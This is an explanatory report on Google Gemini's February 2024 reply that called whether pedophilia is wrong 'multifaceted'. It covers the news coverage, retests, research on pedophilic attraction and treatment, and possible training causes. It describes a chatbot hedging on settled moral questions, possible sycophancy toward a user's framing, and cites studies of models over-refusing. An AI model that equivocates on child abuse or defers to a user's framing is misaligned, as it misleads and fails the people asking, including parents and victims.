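# Google Gemini's February 2024 answer on whether pedophilia is wrong

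## The screenshots and the attempts to reproduce them

On 23 February 2024 Frank McCormick, a conservative commentator and former history teacher, asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether pedophilia is wrong. Gemini called the question "multifaceted", did not answer yes or no, and used the term "minor-attracted person". McCormick posted screenshots of the exchange on X under the name "Chalkboard Heresy". The New York Post reported on them, other outlets followed, and the next day a Google spokesperson told Fox News that the answer was "appalling and inappropriate".

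Google had launched the chatbot as Bard in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini on 8 February 2024, about two weeks before McCormick's question. The app answers users' typed questions with text generated by a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Google also calls its language models Gemini.

At the start of February 2024, Google added an image generator to the Gemini app, and users found that it drew black Vikings, female popes and Native American founding fathers. One request for a German soldier of 1943 produced a white man, a black man and two women of color, according to the Daily Mail's *Now Google's 'absurdly woke' Gemini AI refuses to condemn pedophilia as wrong* (2024). Some users could not get a picture of a white person at all. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* explained that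 chatbots of the time often rewrote users' image requests to get a more varied set of people. Google paused the feature on 22 February, as Morris (2024) reported for Fortune in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Users then looked for similar faults in the written replies, and McCormick's screenshots appeared a day later. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, files the pictures and the pedophilia answer under a single incident.

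Much of the argument over the answer is about what "pedophilia" means. In clinical use it means a sexual attraction to prepubescent children, whether or not the person ever acts on it. In everyday speech it often means child sexual abuse. Such abuse is a grave crime whoever commits it, and some offenders do not have pedophilia in the clinical sense. So "Is pedophilia wrong?" can be about abuse, which is plainly wrong, or about whether a person does wrong merely by having the attraction. Some researchers and advocates use the term "minor-attracted person" (MAP) for someone sexually attracted to minors, while others reject it.

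### The exchange

Fox News printed more of the first reply than the other outlets did. In its account, McCormick asked "Is pedophilia wrong", and Gemini began by saying that the question "requires a nuanced answer that goes beyond a simple yes or no". After the label "Having an attraction", Gemini defined pedophilia, "also known as minor-attracted person (MAP) status", as an involuntary sexual attraction to prepubescent children. It then said that "attractions are not actions" and that people "cannot control who they are attracted to".

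That is the clinical definition. The quoted text doesn't mention that many people use the word to mean abuse, or that the answer would be different for someone who meant abuse. Saying so in one sentence at the top might have prevented most of what followed.

McCormick then asked whether minor-attracted people are evil. Both the Daily Mail and OutKick's *Google Gemini Won't Say Pedophilia Is Wrong* (2024) report that the reply opened with a flat "No". The rest of the reply, pieced together from several reports, was that not everyone with pedophilia has abused or will abuse a child, that many "actively fight their urges and never harm a child", and that labeling all of them evil is "inaccurate and harmful". Fox also includes a sentence on how stigma can discourage people from seeking help. The Daily Mail and OutKick include one on how generalizing about whole groups can lead to discrimination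 and prejudice.

Brussels Signal's *Users keep attacking Google AI-tool, now over its text-only results* (2024) quotes what looks like the same reply, without naming McCormick, and adds the phrase "does not inherently make someone evil". Its version of the sentence about labels is missing the word "all". Without that word, the sentence rejects calling anyone with the interest evil, instead of only rejecting the generalization that they all are. Fox, OutKick and the Daily Mail include the word, so Brussels Signal probably dropped it in copying.

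According to OutKick, Gemini used the term "minor-attracted" first, and McCormick repeated it in the follow-up question. A chatbot also works from the whole conversation so far, so the reply about evil could build on the earlier distinction between attraction and action. The two replies look worse together than either does alone, because Gemini gave no yes or no when asked whether pedophilia is wrong but immediately said no when asked whether the people who have it are evil.

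### Three versions of the question

The outlets report McCormick's question differently. Fox gives it as "Is pedophilia wrong". The Daily Mail and OutKick write that McCormick asked if it is wrong for adults to "sexually prey on children". The Washington Times (2024) reports that the question was whether it is wrong for adults to be attracted to minors.

These are very different questions. Preying on children is abuse, and a reply that called its wrongness "multifaceted" would be indefensible. Fox's version is ambiguous. The Washington Times's version concerns only attraction, and "minors" includes teenagers, who fall outside the clinical definition of pedophilia.

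Fox probably has the question's wording right. It is the only outlet that puts the whole question in quotation marks, while the others paraphrase. The reply's first sentence also refers to the question of whether pedophilia is "wrong", which closely matches Fox's wording and would be a strange way to restate a question about adults preying on children. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Gemini Incident Continues* (2024), a long commentary on the affair, quotes the question in the same form as Fox. The "prey on children" version reads like a paraphrase by a journalist who took "pedophilia" in its everyday sense. Since two outlets use the identical phrase, at least one of them likely borrowed it.

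Dan Pulcrano, who heads the company that publishes the local news site San Jose Inside, wrote in its column *Artificial Intelligence Thinks It’s Perfectly Ready to Serve* that the chatbot had distinguished being attracted to children from acting on it, and had called acting on it clearly wrong. The label "Having an attraction" fits this account, because it looks like the first of two labels, with the second covering actions. But Fox, the Daily Mail, OutKick and The Washington Times quote no such passage, and Pulcrano does not quote its words either. His column is also a polemic against what it calls the "pedophile-focused right". The passage probably existed, but the press coverage does not prove it.

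If Pulcrano read the screenshots correctly, the headline "refuses to condemn pedophilia" is accurate only if "pedophilia" means the attraction. Someone who read that headline together with the Daily Mail's version of the question would wrongly conclude that Gemini had stayed neutral on the abuse of children. The Mail also wrote that the bot "appeared to find favor with abusers". Nothing the Mail quotes supports this, because the sentences in question are about people who never harm a child. Fox was more careful and wrote that the program could not "outright" condemn pedophilia. This is accurate on any version of the text, because Gemini declined to answer yes in its opening sentence.

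### The retests

Three news organizations asked Gemini about the matter themselves. Fox News asked "Is pedophilia wrong?" twice, and it is the only one of the three whose exact wording is on record.

Fox described the reply to its first attempt as similar to McCormick's but shorter. The reply called pedophilia "a serious mental health condition that can have devastating consequences for victims". It added that people who have the condition may or may not act on their urges, and that the thoughts can be distressing even for those who do not. It did not state whether pedophilia is wrong. The second reply began "I'm sorry, but I can't answer that question", but went on to call pedophilia a serious mental health disorder and state that "it is never right". It ended with advice to seek professional help and a link to RAINN, the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network, which runs a crisis hotline.

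The Daily Mail does not print the question it asked Gemini, but it called the reply "far more measured". The reply described pedophilia as a serious mental health disorder that can lead to child sexual abuse, which it called "a devastating crime that can have lifelong consequences for victims". It added that pedophilia is not a choice and that people who have it can get help. The New York Post's attempt is known only through a one-sentence summary in The Washington Times. According to that summary, Gemini cited the American Psychiatric Association's classification of pedophilia as a serious mental disorder and said that it is not a lifestyle choice.

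None of these replies, as the outlets report them, contains "multifaceted" or "minor-attracted person", the two terms that had caused most of the offense. Like the reply in McCormick's screenshot, they give a clinical description in response to a moral question. Only Fox's second reply includes a plain moral judgment of pedophilia, which follows an apology for not being able to answer.

The two replies Fox received are also more confused than the one that caused the scandal. The first switches from the clinical sense of "pedophilia" to the everyday one within a single sentence, since an attraction alone doesn't have "victims". "Never right" is an odd description of a mental disorder, though it would be natural for abuse. The reply to the Daily Mail is the clearest because it names the disorder and the crime separately and condemns the crime.

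The retests make the screenshots more believable, because within days Gemini was giving other people similar answers on the same subject, with qualifications instead of a verdict. The retests do not confirm the exact text, and they give almost no idea of how often it came up. Neither Fox nor the Daily Mail reports trying the follow-up about evil, so that half of the exchange rests on the screenshots.

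Google may also have changed Gemini while news outlets were testing it. In its statement to Fox, Google promised an update to stop Gemini from showing the response. The Daily Mail printed the same statement and remarked that the answer was much milder by the time it asked, so it may have tested a version that Google had already changed. The update could even have arrived between Fox's two attempts, which would explain why the first reply was much like McCormick's and the second offered an apology and a helpline. Ordinary randomness in Gemini's answers would explain the difference equally well, and two attempts are too few to determine the cause.

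Google's reaction is the better evidence that the exchange was real, because the company criticized the answer and did not dispute that Gemini had produced it.

### How other viral answers held up

Dozens of Gemini screenshots circulated that weekend, and some passed a much stricter test than this one did. Sean Davis, co-founder of the conservative magazine The Federalist, had asked whether Stalin or Libs of TikTok, a conservative social media account, was responsible for more harm to the world. Gemini answered that the issue was very complex and that it was hard to say. Fox entered the same prompt that Saturday and got nearly the same reply, including the phrase "no easy answer". On 25 February the statistician Nate Silver repeated a question about whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeted memes had hurt society more. "I was able to replicate this!" Silver wrote, in a post that Stratechery,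 a technology business newsletter, reproduced. Mowshowitz notes that the reply Silver got was worded differently but equivocated in the same way.

These cases also make McCormick's screenshot more plausible. The app would not say that Stalin had done more harm than a social media account, so it was clearly prone to treating easy moral questions as hard ones, and the word "multifaceted" fits that pattern.

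Another screenshot from that weekend came from an X user called TexasLindsay, who reported asking Gemini for a poem in the style of Catturd, a right-wing commentator. The reported response was a refusal alleging that Catturd's content endangers children, followed by RAINN's phone number. TexasLindsay reported an identical response for Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman. Catturd called the claims "blatant lies" and threatened to sue Google. The accusation did not appear when The Daily Dot tried the same request for its article *‘They’ve crossed the line’*. One attempt produced "I'm still learning how to answer this question" and a suggestion to try Google Search. In another, Gemini declined to write the poem, saying that it avoids promoting people known for disinformation or harmful behavior online. Google had not replied to The Daily Dot by publication.

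The Daily Dot's failure to reproduce the screenshot does not show that TexasLindsay made it up. Its referral to RAINN matches the end of Fox's second reply, so Gemini was including that referral in some answers that week, although a forger could have known this too. The evidence is still much weaker than in McCormick's case, because no second person is on record as having seen a similar accusation and Google never acknowledged it.

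Mowshowitz retested many of the viral examples on about 27 February. Gemini still refused to recommend eating more meat, but it now wrote a birthday toast for Jeff Bezos, which it had refused to do for another user. It also no longer equivocated over Musk and Hitler, and produced text calling the comparison deeply offensive. Mowshowitz argues that Google tends to patch an answer quickly once it has millions of views, so failing to reproduce a screenshot a few days later is weak evidence against it.

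### Chance and the arithmetic of retesting

Even without any patch, two people who type the same words into Gemini can get different answers. The language model generates each reply piece by piece rather than looking up a stored one. At each position in the text, it calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next, and the software picks one partly at random, a process called sampling. Each choice affects the probabilities for what follows, so a small difference early on can change the whole reply. For example, a reply that begins "The question of whether" is likely to continue with a discussion of views, while one that begins "Pedophilia is a serious mental health" is likely to continue with a medical definition. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* say that language models are "probabilistic" and keep producing new and different responses to what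 users type.

Some simple arithmetic shows how little a handful of retests can establish. The rates here are purely illustrative, since nobody has published the real one. Suppose a reply like McCormick's came up 30% of the time. Each new attempt then has a 70% chance of missing it, and the chance that three attempts all miss is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or about 34%. The press reported four replies, and four misses in a row would happen about 24% of the time. An answer that came up nearly one time in three could easily have escaped every reporter who went looking for it. It would take nine straight misses to push the chance below 5%, the usual threshold for ruling something out.

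Suppose the reply came up 1% of the time. If a thousand people each asked once, about ten would get it on average, and the chance that nobody would is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Only one person who got it would have to post a screenshot for the public to see the reply. In the last week of February, many people were trying to get answers from Gemini that would embarrass Google, and those who got a sensible answer had little reason to share it.

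Both calculations assume that every attempt used the same wording in a new chat and that the product did not change. The real retests may well have broken all these conditions, which would make them even less informative.

Mowshowitz suggests that when an example with hundreds of thousands or millions of views turns out to be a fluke, people will presumably point it out. This check works reasonably well against forgeries and one-off glitches, but badly for estimating how often Gemini gives a particular reply. A person who tries once and gets a bland paragraph about mental health has learned very little about the rate, and a reply that appears 1% of the time will keep turning up for some users.

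A screenshot therefore shows that an answer is possible, but not whether it is typical. Asking the question thirty times in new chats before Google's update would have been enough to distinguish the two cases above, because a reply with a 30% chance of appearing would have appeared about nine times, and one with a 1% chance most likely not at all. Fox reported two attempts, and none of the other outlets reported more.

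## Whether the answer's claims were true

Gemini claimed that pedophilic attraction is involuntary and different from acting on it, that many people who have it never harm a child, and that stigma can keep people from seeking help. The research evidence for these claims is uneven, and it is weakest on whether the help works.

### Attraction, disorder and act

The DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, distinguishes pedophilic interest from pedophilic disorder. The interest consists of recurrent, intense sexual fantasies or urges about prepubescent children, generally 13 or younger, over at least six months. It becomes a disorder if the person has acted on the urges, or if the urges or fantasies cause marked distress or difficulty in relationships. The person must also be at least 16 and at least five years older than the child. Beier, Nentzl and colleagues (2024)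 point out in *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials* that the attraction alone is neither a crime nor a diagnosable disorder.

Gemini's line that "attractions are not actions" fits this definition. The milder replies that reporters got later are less accurate on this point. The Daily Mail got the reply that pedophilia is a serious mental health disorder, but under the DSM-5 that is true of only some people who have the attraction.

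The research also supports the word "involuntary". Sexual interest in children typically appears in adolescence, according to *A Feasibility Study of a Canadian Child Sexual Abuse Perpetration Prevention Program* (Stephens, McPhail and colleagues, 2026). Beier and colleagues treat it as largely stable over time. Some men in their study had entered therapy hoping for a cure, but the therapists tried to help them control their behavior and did not try to change the attraction.

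Nobody has established what causes pedophilia. Stephens and colleagues note that people with a sexual interest in children report elevated rates of sexual abuse in their own childhoods. *Pedohebephilia and Perceived Non-coercive Childhood Sexual Experiences* (2022) compared men with convictions for sexual offenses and men without them, all of whom were attracted to children. The convicted men reported more childhood abuse, with small to medium differences. Both findings rely on adults' memories, and the second concerns who is convicted, so it can't explain where the attraction comes from.

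A sexual interest in children is not the same as abusing them, but Stephens and colleagues write that it is a strong risk factor for starting to abuse children and for continuing. Gemini left out this important point, at least in the text that news outlets quoted.

### How many never abuse a child

Gemini's statement that not everyone with pedophilia has abused or will abuse a child is easy to defend, since a single exception would make it true. Supporting the claim that "many" never harm a child requires data on how many never do.

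*Preventing Child Sexual Abuse in the 'Dunkelfeld'* (Beier, von Heyden and colleagues, 2025) cites data from more than 4,100 users of Troubled Desire, an anonymous self-help app. Among users who reported a sexual interest in children, 41.5% said they had sexually abused a child and 72.8% said they had used images or videos of abuse. The 2024 study followed 56 men who had completed therapy in Germany, and 26 of them (46%) had abused a child before treatment. In both groups, more than half said they had never abused a child themselves.

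"Never harm a child" also rules out using abuse images, because making them requires abusing a child and the victims go on suffering as the images circulate. Only nine of the 56 men, about one in six, had neither abused a child nor used such material before treatment.

Neither group is representative of everyone with the attraction. People tend to enter therapy because they have offended or are afraid they will, and nine of the men in the German study had sought help shortly after abusing a child. People who have never come close to offending are less likely to appear in this kind of research, so the figures may overstate how common abuse is. But participants may also hide crimes, and a man who has not offended by 30 may still do so at 50, which would make the figures too low.

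Researchers know more about the reverse question of how many offenders have pedophilia. *Prevalence of pedophilia in a forensic psychiatric population in Switzerland* (2025) and *Differentiating Men With Sexual Interest in Children* (2026) both stress that some people abuse children without being especially attracted to them. The second paper describes men who offend opportunistically, or while they are stressed, isolated, or abusing drugs and alcohol. According to Bergner-Koether et al., only around half of those convicted of child sexual abuse or abuse-image offenses report an attraction to minors, and 17% of imprisoned abusers in one study were attracted exclusively to children. Jahnke et al. put the share of offenders with pedophilic preferences lower, at 25% to 50%.

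It would be a mistake to read "half of offenders have pedophilia" as "half of people with pedophilia offend". A rough calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Sichert, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des § 65d Absatz 1*, a German bill on funding for preventive therapy, cite a survey in which 0.8% of men said they had abused a child. That is 80 men in 10,000. If half of them have pedophilia, that makes 40. Beier and colleagues cite estimates that 1.7% to 5% of men have a sexual interest in children, or 170 to 500 men in 10,000. The share of those men who have abused a child would then be between

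40 / 500 = 8% and 40 / 170 ≈ 24%.

If the survey missed half the abusers, the range would double to between 16% and 47%. The inputs are unreliable, because they come from studies with different definitions and because convicted offenders may differ from those never caught. But even at 47%, Gemini's "many" would still be accurate if it refers to men who have not abused a child themselves. The evidence that many have also never used abuse images is much weaker.

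### Stigma and seeking help

Many people with the attraction do avoid telling anyone. *Outpatient Therapists’ Perspectives on Working With Persons Who Are Sexually Interested* (2022) describes them as reluctant to tell health professionals about it. It also cites a survey in which only 12% of the men who reported a sexual interest in prepubescent children had thought about seeking treatment for it.

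Stigma is a plausible reason, but the studies can't show how much of this reluctance it causes. The same paper cites a review of 14 studies, all of which linked stigma to problems such as depression, shame, isolation and suicidality. The researchers measured stigma and distress at the same time, so stigma may cause the distress, or people who are already depressed may feel more stigmatized. The paper also reports that people attracted to minors overestimate how hostile the public is to them.

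Fear of the law also matters, and it is hard to separate from stigma. In Canada, therapists must report suspected child abuse, including when a child is at risk. Stephens and colleagues describe this duty as a known barrier to seeking therapy. Even so, some people evidently come forward. Their program, which is not anonymous, received 162 referrals between August 2021 and September 2024, and the number rose every year.

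Gemini claimed only that stigma "can" discourage people from seeking help, which is cautious enough to be fair. People who aren't progressives hold this view too. Sichert and colleagues, who sit in the German parliament for the far-right AfD, argue in their bill for anonymous treatment on the grounds that shame and fear of stigma or prosecution keep people from seeking help.

### Whether treatment prevents abuse

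People who argue for reducing stigma usually add that those who get help will abuse fewer children. The best-known attempt to put this into practice is Germany's Prevention Project Dunkelfeld, which started in Berlin in 2005 and offers confidential therapy to people attracted to children. "Dunkelfeld" means "dark field", the German term for crimes that never reach the authorities.

The project's first evaluation compared 53 treated men with 22 on a waiting list. *The German Dunkelfeld Project* (Beier, Grundmann and colleagues, 2015) concluded that therapy could change risk factors and reduce offending-related behavior. But five of the 25 men with a history of abusing children, and 29 of the 32 with a history of using abuse images, reported that the behavior continued during therapy. The study also did not directly compare how much the treated and untreated men had changed. According to Stephens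 and colleagues, other researchers who made that comparison found no significant difference, although the average effect was small and favored treatment. With only 75 men, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

The 2024 follow-up lasted about six years on average. Two of the 26 men who had abused a child before treatment did so again (7.7%), but with so few men the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 24%. Of the 46 who had used abuse images, 41 used them again (89%), though often less severe material. None of the men without a history of abusing children reported starting. Attitudes that excuse abuse weakened during therapy, then moved back toward their earlier level. The study had no control group, so it can't show what the men would have done without therapy.

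König (2025), in *The German 'Dunkelfeld' Approach*, criticizes the project because 70 of the 126 men who completed treatment are missing from the follow-up, and people who drop out of contact may be more likely to reoffend. König also objects that all the results are self-reported, and because the project guarantees anonymity, nobody can check them against criminal records. Finally, König suspects that the therapy could do harm, because a meta-analysis found that treating low-risk sex offenders increased reoffending.

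In their 2025 reply, Beier and colleagues argue that criminal records miss nearly everything the project is meant to prevent. In German registry data, 5.7% of people convicted over abuse images were convicted of another such offense within six years, while Dunkelfeld patients admit to rates many times higher. They also reject the "low-risk" label because it comes from tools designed to predict convictions.

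They are right about the records, which would have made the therapy look almost perfect. The follow-up had no comparison group, so König is right that it can't show that the therapy works, but it can't show harm either. A randomized trial would address this, and Beier and colleagues say one is part of an independent evaluation of the German projects. Sichert and colleagues wrote that the evaluation would run until 30 June 2026.

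Researchers in Sweden have already run a randomized trial of a different program, Prevent It, an eight-week online therapy for people who use child sexual abuse images. *Effects of internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy on use of child sexual abuse* (Lätth, Landgren and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The trial recruited 160 anonymous participants, mostly from forums on the Darknet, a hidden part of the internet. Half got Prevent It and half got a placebo course that looked like therapy but left out the techniques thought to change behavior.

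Viewing time fell more in the Prevent It group. The effect size was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. The trial has serious weaknesses:

- Only 46% of the Prevent It group and 63% of the placebo group reported their viewing time at the end of treatment. A month later it was 20% and 30%.
- The Prevent It group started out watching more, at 6.7 hours a week against 4.8. Unusually high values tend to fall on their own, so some of the extra drop may have nothing to do with the therapy.
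- The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people stopped completely.

The main outcome was also viewing time, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the program prevents participants from abusing children in person. A second trial, of Prevent It 2.0, enrolled 203 people and finished in February 2025, according to BiotechHunter's *Prevent It 2.0/GPP*.

*A randomized controlled add-on trial of fluoxetine and cognitive behavioral therapy* (2024) states that there is no firm evidence that psychological treatment reduces reoffending among people who have sexually abused children. Offering treatment is still reasonable, since even a small effect could spare some children from abuse. But the claim that less stigma means less abuse goes beyond the evidence.

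### The term "minor-attracted person"

B4U-ACT, an organization founded in Maryland in 2003 to connect people attracted to minors with therapists, did much to spread the term "minor-attracted person". Some researchers adopted it, and it appears in the title of *The Internalization of Social Stigma Among Minor-Attracted Persons* (2020). Others avoid it, and Stephens and colleagues, for example, write of people "with sexual interest in children", which is plainer and just as neutral.

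Critics object that the term makes an attraction to children sound like an acceptable identity, comparable to being gay, and leaves out any hint of danger to the child. Defenders reply that people won't contact a therapist who uses a word they associate with child abusers, and that neutral wording brings them into treatment. The defenders' claim is plausible, but it should be tested by measuring whether the wording changes how many people come forward.

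*Pedophile, Child Lover, or Minor-Attracted Person?* (2022) surveyed people whom the label "minor-attracted person" describes and found that they disagree about it. Some preferred it as less stigmatizing, while others expected any new word to pick up the old stigma. One respondent liked that it also covers attraction to other age groups. Gemini's answer was wrong to treat the term as another name for pedophilia, because the term is broader.

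The phrase was already notorious in the United States. In November 2021, Old Dominion University in Virginia placed Allyn Walker, an assistant professor of sociology and criminal justice, on leave after an outcry over an interview about Walker's book on people who are attracted to minors but don't offend. Walker had used the term and argued that people can't control their attractions, so moral judgment should apply to their actions. Critics saw this as normalizing pedophilia. Walker replied that child sexual abuse is never acceptable and that the research was meant to prevent it, but agreed to leave the university when the contract ended in 2022. Gemini's answer used the same term and nearly the same argument, so readers who remembered the dispute understandably took it as a political statement.

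### Accuracy and adequacy

Apart from the mix-up over terms, most of what Gemini wrote was defensible, but it was still a bad answer. People who mean abuse when they ask whether pedophilia is wrong need to hear yes before anything about diagnosis. A parent or a victim who gets a paragraph on involuntary attraction instead could reasonably conclude that the chatbot treats child abuse as debatable. If Gemini did condemn acting on the attraction further down, as Pulcrano's column suggests, that was the most important sentence and should have come first.

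The reply to the Daily Mail shows that the clinical facts and the condemnation fit together easily. A better reply could have been just as short:

> Yes, sexually abusing a child is always gravely wrong, and so is using images of abuse. In medicine, "pedophilia" means the attraction itself. People don't choose it, but they are responsible for never acting on it. Anyone worried about their own thoughts should seek professional help now, and anyone who thinks a child is in danger should call the police.

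## How a chatbot comes to hedge on a moral question

Google has never explained why Gemini gave this answer. Its statement to Fox News promised an update but gave no cause, so any account of the cause is an inference from Google's documents and from research on other chatbots. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that developers disclose only part of how they shape a chatbot's replies, so it is usually hard for outsiders to tell which step produced a given behavior.

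Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* is the most readable guide to those steps. Google last updated it on 25 July 2024, five months after McCormick's question, and may have changed some of the rules in between. The company's technical report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (December 2023), is a useful check on it. A revised version of the report covers Pro 1.0 and Ultra 1.0, the models behind the app in February 2024.

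### Learning from public text

A language model learns to predict words from public text, so its reply to "Is pedophilia wrong?" depends partly on what people have written about that question. Few people write out a serious answer, because nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* describes this problem with the question "should you insult someone to prevent a murder?" The answer is common sense, but serious answers rarely appear in public text. The people who do discuss pedophilia at length are probably clinicians, researchers and advocates, who tend to separate the attraction from the act. Some of them use "minor-attracted person", and a model could easily learn the term as a synonym for "pedophile". That would explain Gemini's odd phrase "minor-attracted person (MAP) status".

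Before training, Google also filters out text likely to produce replies that break its policies. Those policies cover hate speech, so the filters may have removed furious denunciations of pedophiles and left a larger share of clinical writing. This is a guess, since Google has not published what the filters removed.

The clinical sense of "pedophilia" explains most of Gemini's first reply, as well as the clinical descriptions reporters got when they tried the question themselves. It doesn't explain why Gemini refused to say yes or no, because a reply can give the clinical facts and still condemn abuse.

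### Example answers and written rules

Next, developers fine-tune the model on example answers that experts write, or that a model writes and experts review. The model learns from these examples what a good reply looks like, including whether to start with a verdict.

To make its model safer, Google collected about 20 categories of questions likely to draw harmful replies. According to *Gemini*, it then used a method loosely based on Constitutional AI, in which a language model revises draft answers to fit written principles. Google put parts of its content policy into the model's instructions and had it rewrite replies or choose between them. The principles varied with the type of question. For "sensitive controversial conversations", such as those about elections, the principle was to stay neutral.

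The answer therefore depends largely on which principle the model applies to the question. If it treats pedophilia as a controversy, the principle for elections would produce something very like "multifaceted". Google also wanted its models to work with general policy concepts instead of individual examples of harm, so that the training would carry over to new questions. But a model trained this way can also apply a concept to questions that the concept doesn't fit.

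The neutrality rule is older than the incident. Fox Business' *Google’s ChatGPT rival Bard takes different tone when asked same question* quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that the app, then still called Bard, "strives to provide users with multiple perspectives". The technical report limits multiple perspectives to questions without a consensus, and otherwise calls for neutral answers based on consensus facts. Under that version, a user who asks whether child abuse is wrong should get a plain yes.

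Under the looser wording of the July 2024 overview, Gemini should offer a range of views on subjective topics, including anything that "cannot be verified by primary source facts or authoritative sources". Google gives opinions about what is "best" or "worst" as examples. No primary source can verify a moral judgment the way it can verify a date, so the rule, read literally, also treats "Is child abuse wrong?" as a subjective question.

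Google's products had already treated other settled moral questions as open. In August 2023, the Tom's Hardware article *Google's AI Bots Tout 'Benefits' of Genocide, Slavery, Fascism, Other Evils* reported that Bard and Google's experimental search AI would offer arguments in favor of slavery and genocide. Still, the perspectives rule fits only the first sentence of the reply to McCormick, because the rest of the quoted text gives only the clinical view.

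The second reply fits a different rule much better, which is to answer "no" and warn about prejudice when asked whether a group is evil. To train its models against hate speech, Google had language models write test questions from seed keywords, such as words for a particular demographic. That process could easily produce questions of the form "Are [group] evil?", for which a "no" and a warning would be the right reply. McCormick's second question has this form, "minor-attracted people" sounds like the name of a demographic, and Gemini gave that kind of reply.

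Of the known policies, this one most closely matches the text of the answer. It makes sense for ethnic and religious groups, because belonging to one doesn't make a person more dangerous, but much less sense for people whose attraction is itself a risk factor for abuse.

Newer models have also applied rules too broadly. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested seven families of models on requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. The models declined 75% of the time, sometimes even after engaging with the reason the rule should not apply.

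### Human ratings

Google then has people compare different replies to the same question. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people prefer, and trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

Fabio Motoki, a lecturer at the University of East Anglia, told the New York Post that the problem could come from the people Google recruits as raters or from the instructions it gives them, The Washington Times reported. Either could produce a progressive slant. Google could fix a slant that came from the raters by hiring a wider range of people, but one that came from the instructions would persist whoever did the rating.

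The little public information about rating work suggests that the instructions matter more than the raters' own opinions. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) relays a newspaper interview with a worker who started rating for Google in spring 2024, shortly after the incident. The worker saw a prompt and two replies, chose the reply that best fit the guidelines, and marked any violations. Under that system, raters who prefer a blunt answer must still choose the hedged one if the guidelines favor it. Their opinions affect their choice where the guidelines are vague.

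Time pressure may matter too. In May 2023 a contract worker for Appen, a company that supplied raters, warned the US Congress that the pace of work would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". A rater in a hurry could easily judge a long, calm and qualified reply to be better than a short "yes".

Training on ratings also makes models more inclined to agree with users, because raters tend to prefer agreeable answers. Researchers call this sycophancy. McCormick's second question repeated the term "minor-attracted", and a user who writes that way looks sympathetic to the people it describes, so sycophancy could have made the "no" more likely.

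### Drafts, safety check and ranking

When a user asks a question, the app drafts several replies, which differ partly because of random sampling. It may also draw on Google Search, which could bring in more clinical sources. The app then checks each draft against Google's policies, ranks the remaining ones by quality and shows the best.

The safety check was unlikely to stop this answer. Google says the check is meant to filter out harmful or offensive information, and a calm paragraph about involuntary attraction contains nothing obviously offensive. Its fault was what it left out. A draft that called everyone with pedophilia evil might have been more likely to fail, as hate speech. The ranking could then have favored the hedged draft again, if Google measures quality roughly as its raters do. The overview doesn't explain how Google measures quality.

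Some of Google's controls were crude. Timoneda cites a study in which the company's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian, but only 19% when asked in English.

### Telling the causes apart

Three simple questions would have helped to separate the main candidates:

| Cause | "Is it wrong to sexually abuse a child?" | "Is slavery wrong?" | "Are burglars evil?" |
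|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical sense of "pedophilia" | Plain yes | Plain yes | No prediction |
| Multiple-perspectives rule | Hedging | Hedging | Hedging |
| Rule about groups | Plain yes | Plain yes | No, with a warning about generalizing |

Anyone could have asked these questions in February 2024, ideally a few dozen times each. The app now runs on later models, so testing it today would reveal little about the earlier model.

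Google could learn more from its own records. The public text was responsible if the model already gave this kind of answer before fine-tuning, but if the answer appeared only afterwards, the cause was the examples or the ratings. To test Motoki's explanation, Google could have raters with different politics judge the same pairs of replies, then change the instructions while keeping the same raters.

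The answer probably had several causes. Gemini also equivocated about Stalin that weekend, which suggests a general tendency to hedge and would explain the opening sentence. The clinical sense of "pedophilia" explains the body of the first reply, and the rule about groups explains the second reply. A political slant among raters is possible, but the text can be explained without it.

### Research on moral hedging

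Most of the 28 language models tested in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) chose the commonsense action when a moral scenario had a clear right answer and were uncertain when it did not. The study used 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. In one clear scenario, a driver could wait for a pedestrian or accelerate into them. In an ambiguous one, a terminally ill mother asked for help to die.

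Some models were uncertain even in clear cases, and the study separated two reasons for this. It put each scenario in six forms, sampled several answers to each, and measured uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers that choose each action. With two actions, an even split gives 1 bit and complete agreement gives 0. Suppose a model picks the right action 95% of the time with one wording and 5% with another. Each wording alone gives only about 0.29 bits, but the combined answers split evenly and give 1 bit. That model is sensitive to wording. A model that splits evenly under every wording is uncertain about the scenario itself.

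However, the models had to choose between two actions, while McCormick's question let Gemini answer at length. A model that picks the right action from two options can still obscure that judgment with qualifications when it writes freely.

Later studies also suggest that developers add the hedging. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models deciding which of two patients should get a kidney expressed indecision much less often than people did. *MillStone* (2025) explicitly asked nine models to take a stance on controversial issues, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often refused. The researchers suspected that Anthropic had trained it to do so. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet occasionally declined to judge a dilemma on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences. The researchers then sent a standard follow-up telling the model to choose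 from the options.

Small changes in a question's wording can also change a model's answer. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models preferred doing nothing over acting more strongly than human participants did. All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could change the decision even when the action stayed the same. This tendency might have contributed to the flat "no" in McCormick's second exchange, though Cheung and colleagues studied dilemmas about what to do, not questions about whether people are evil.

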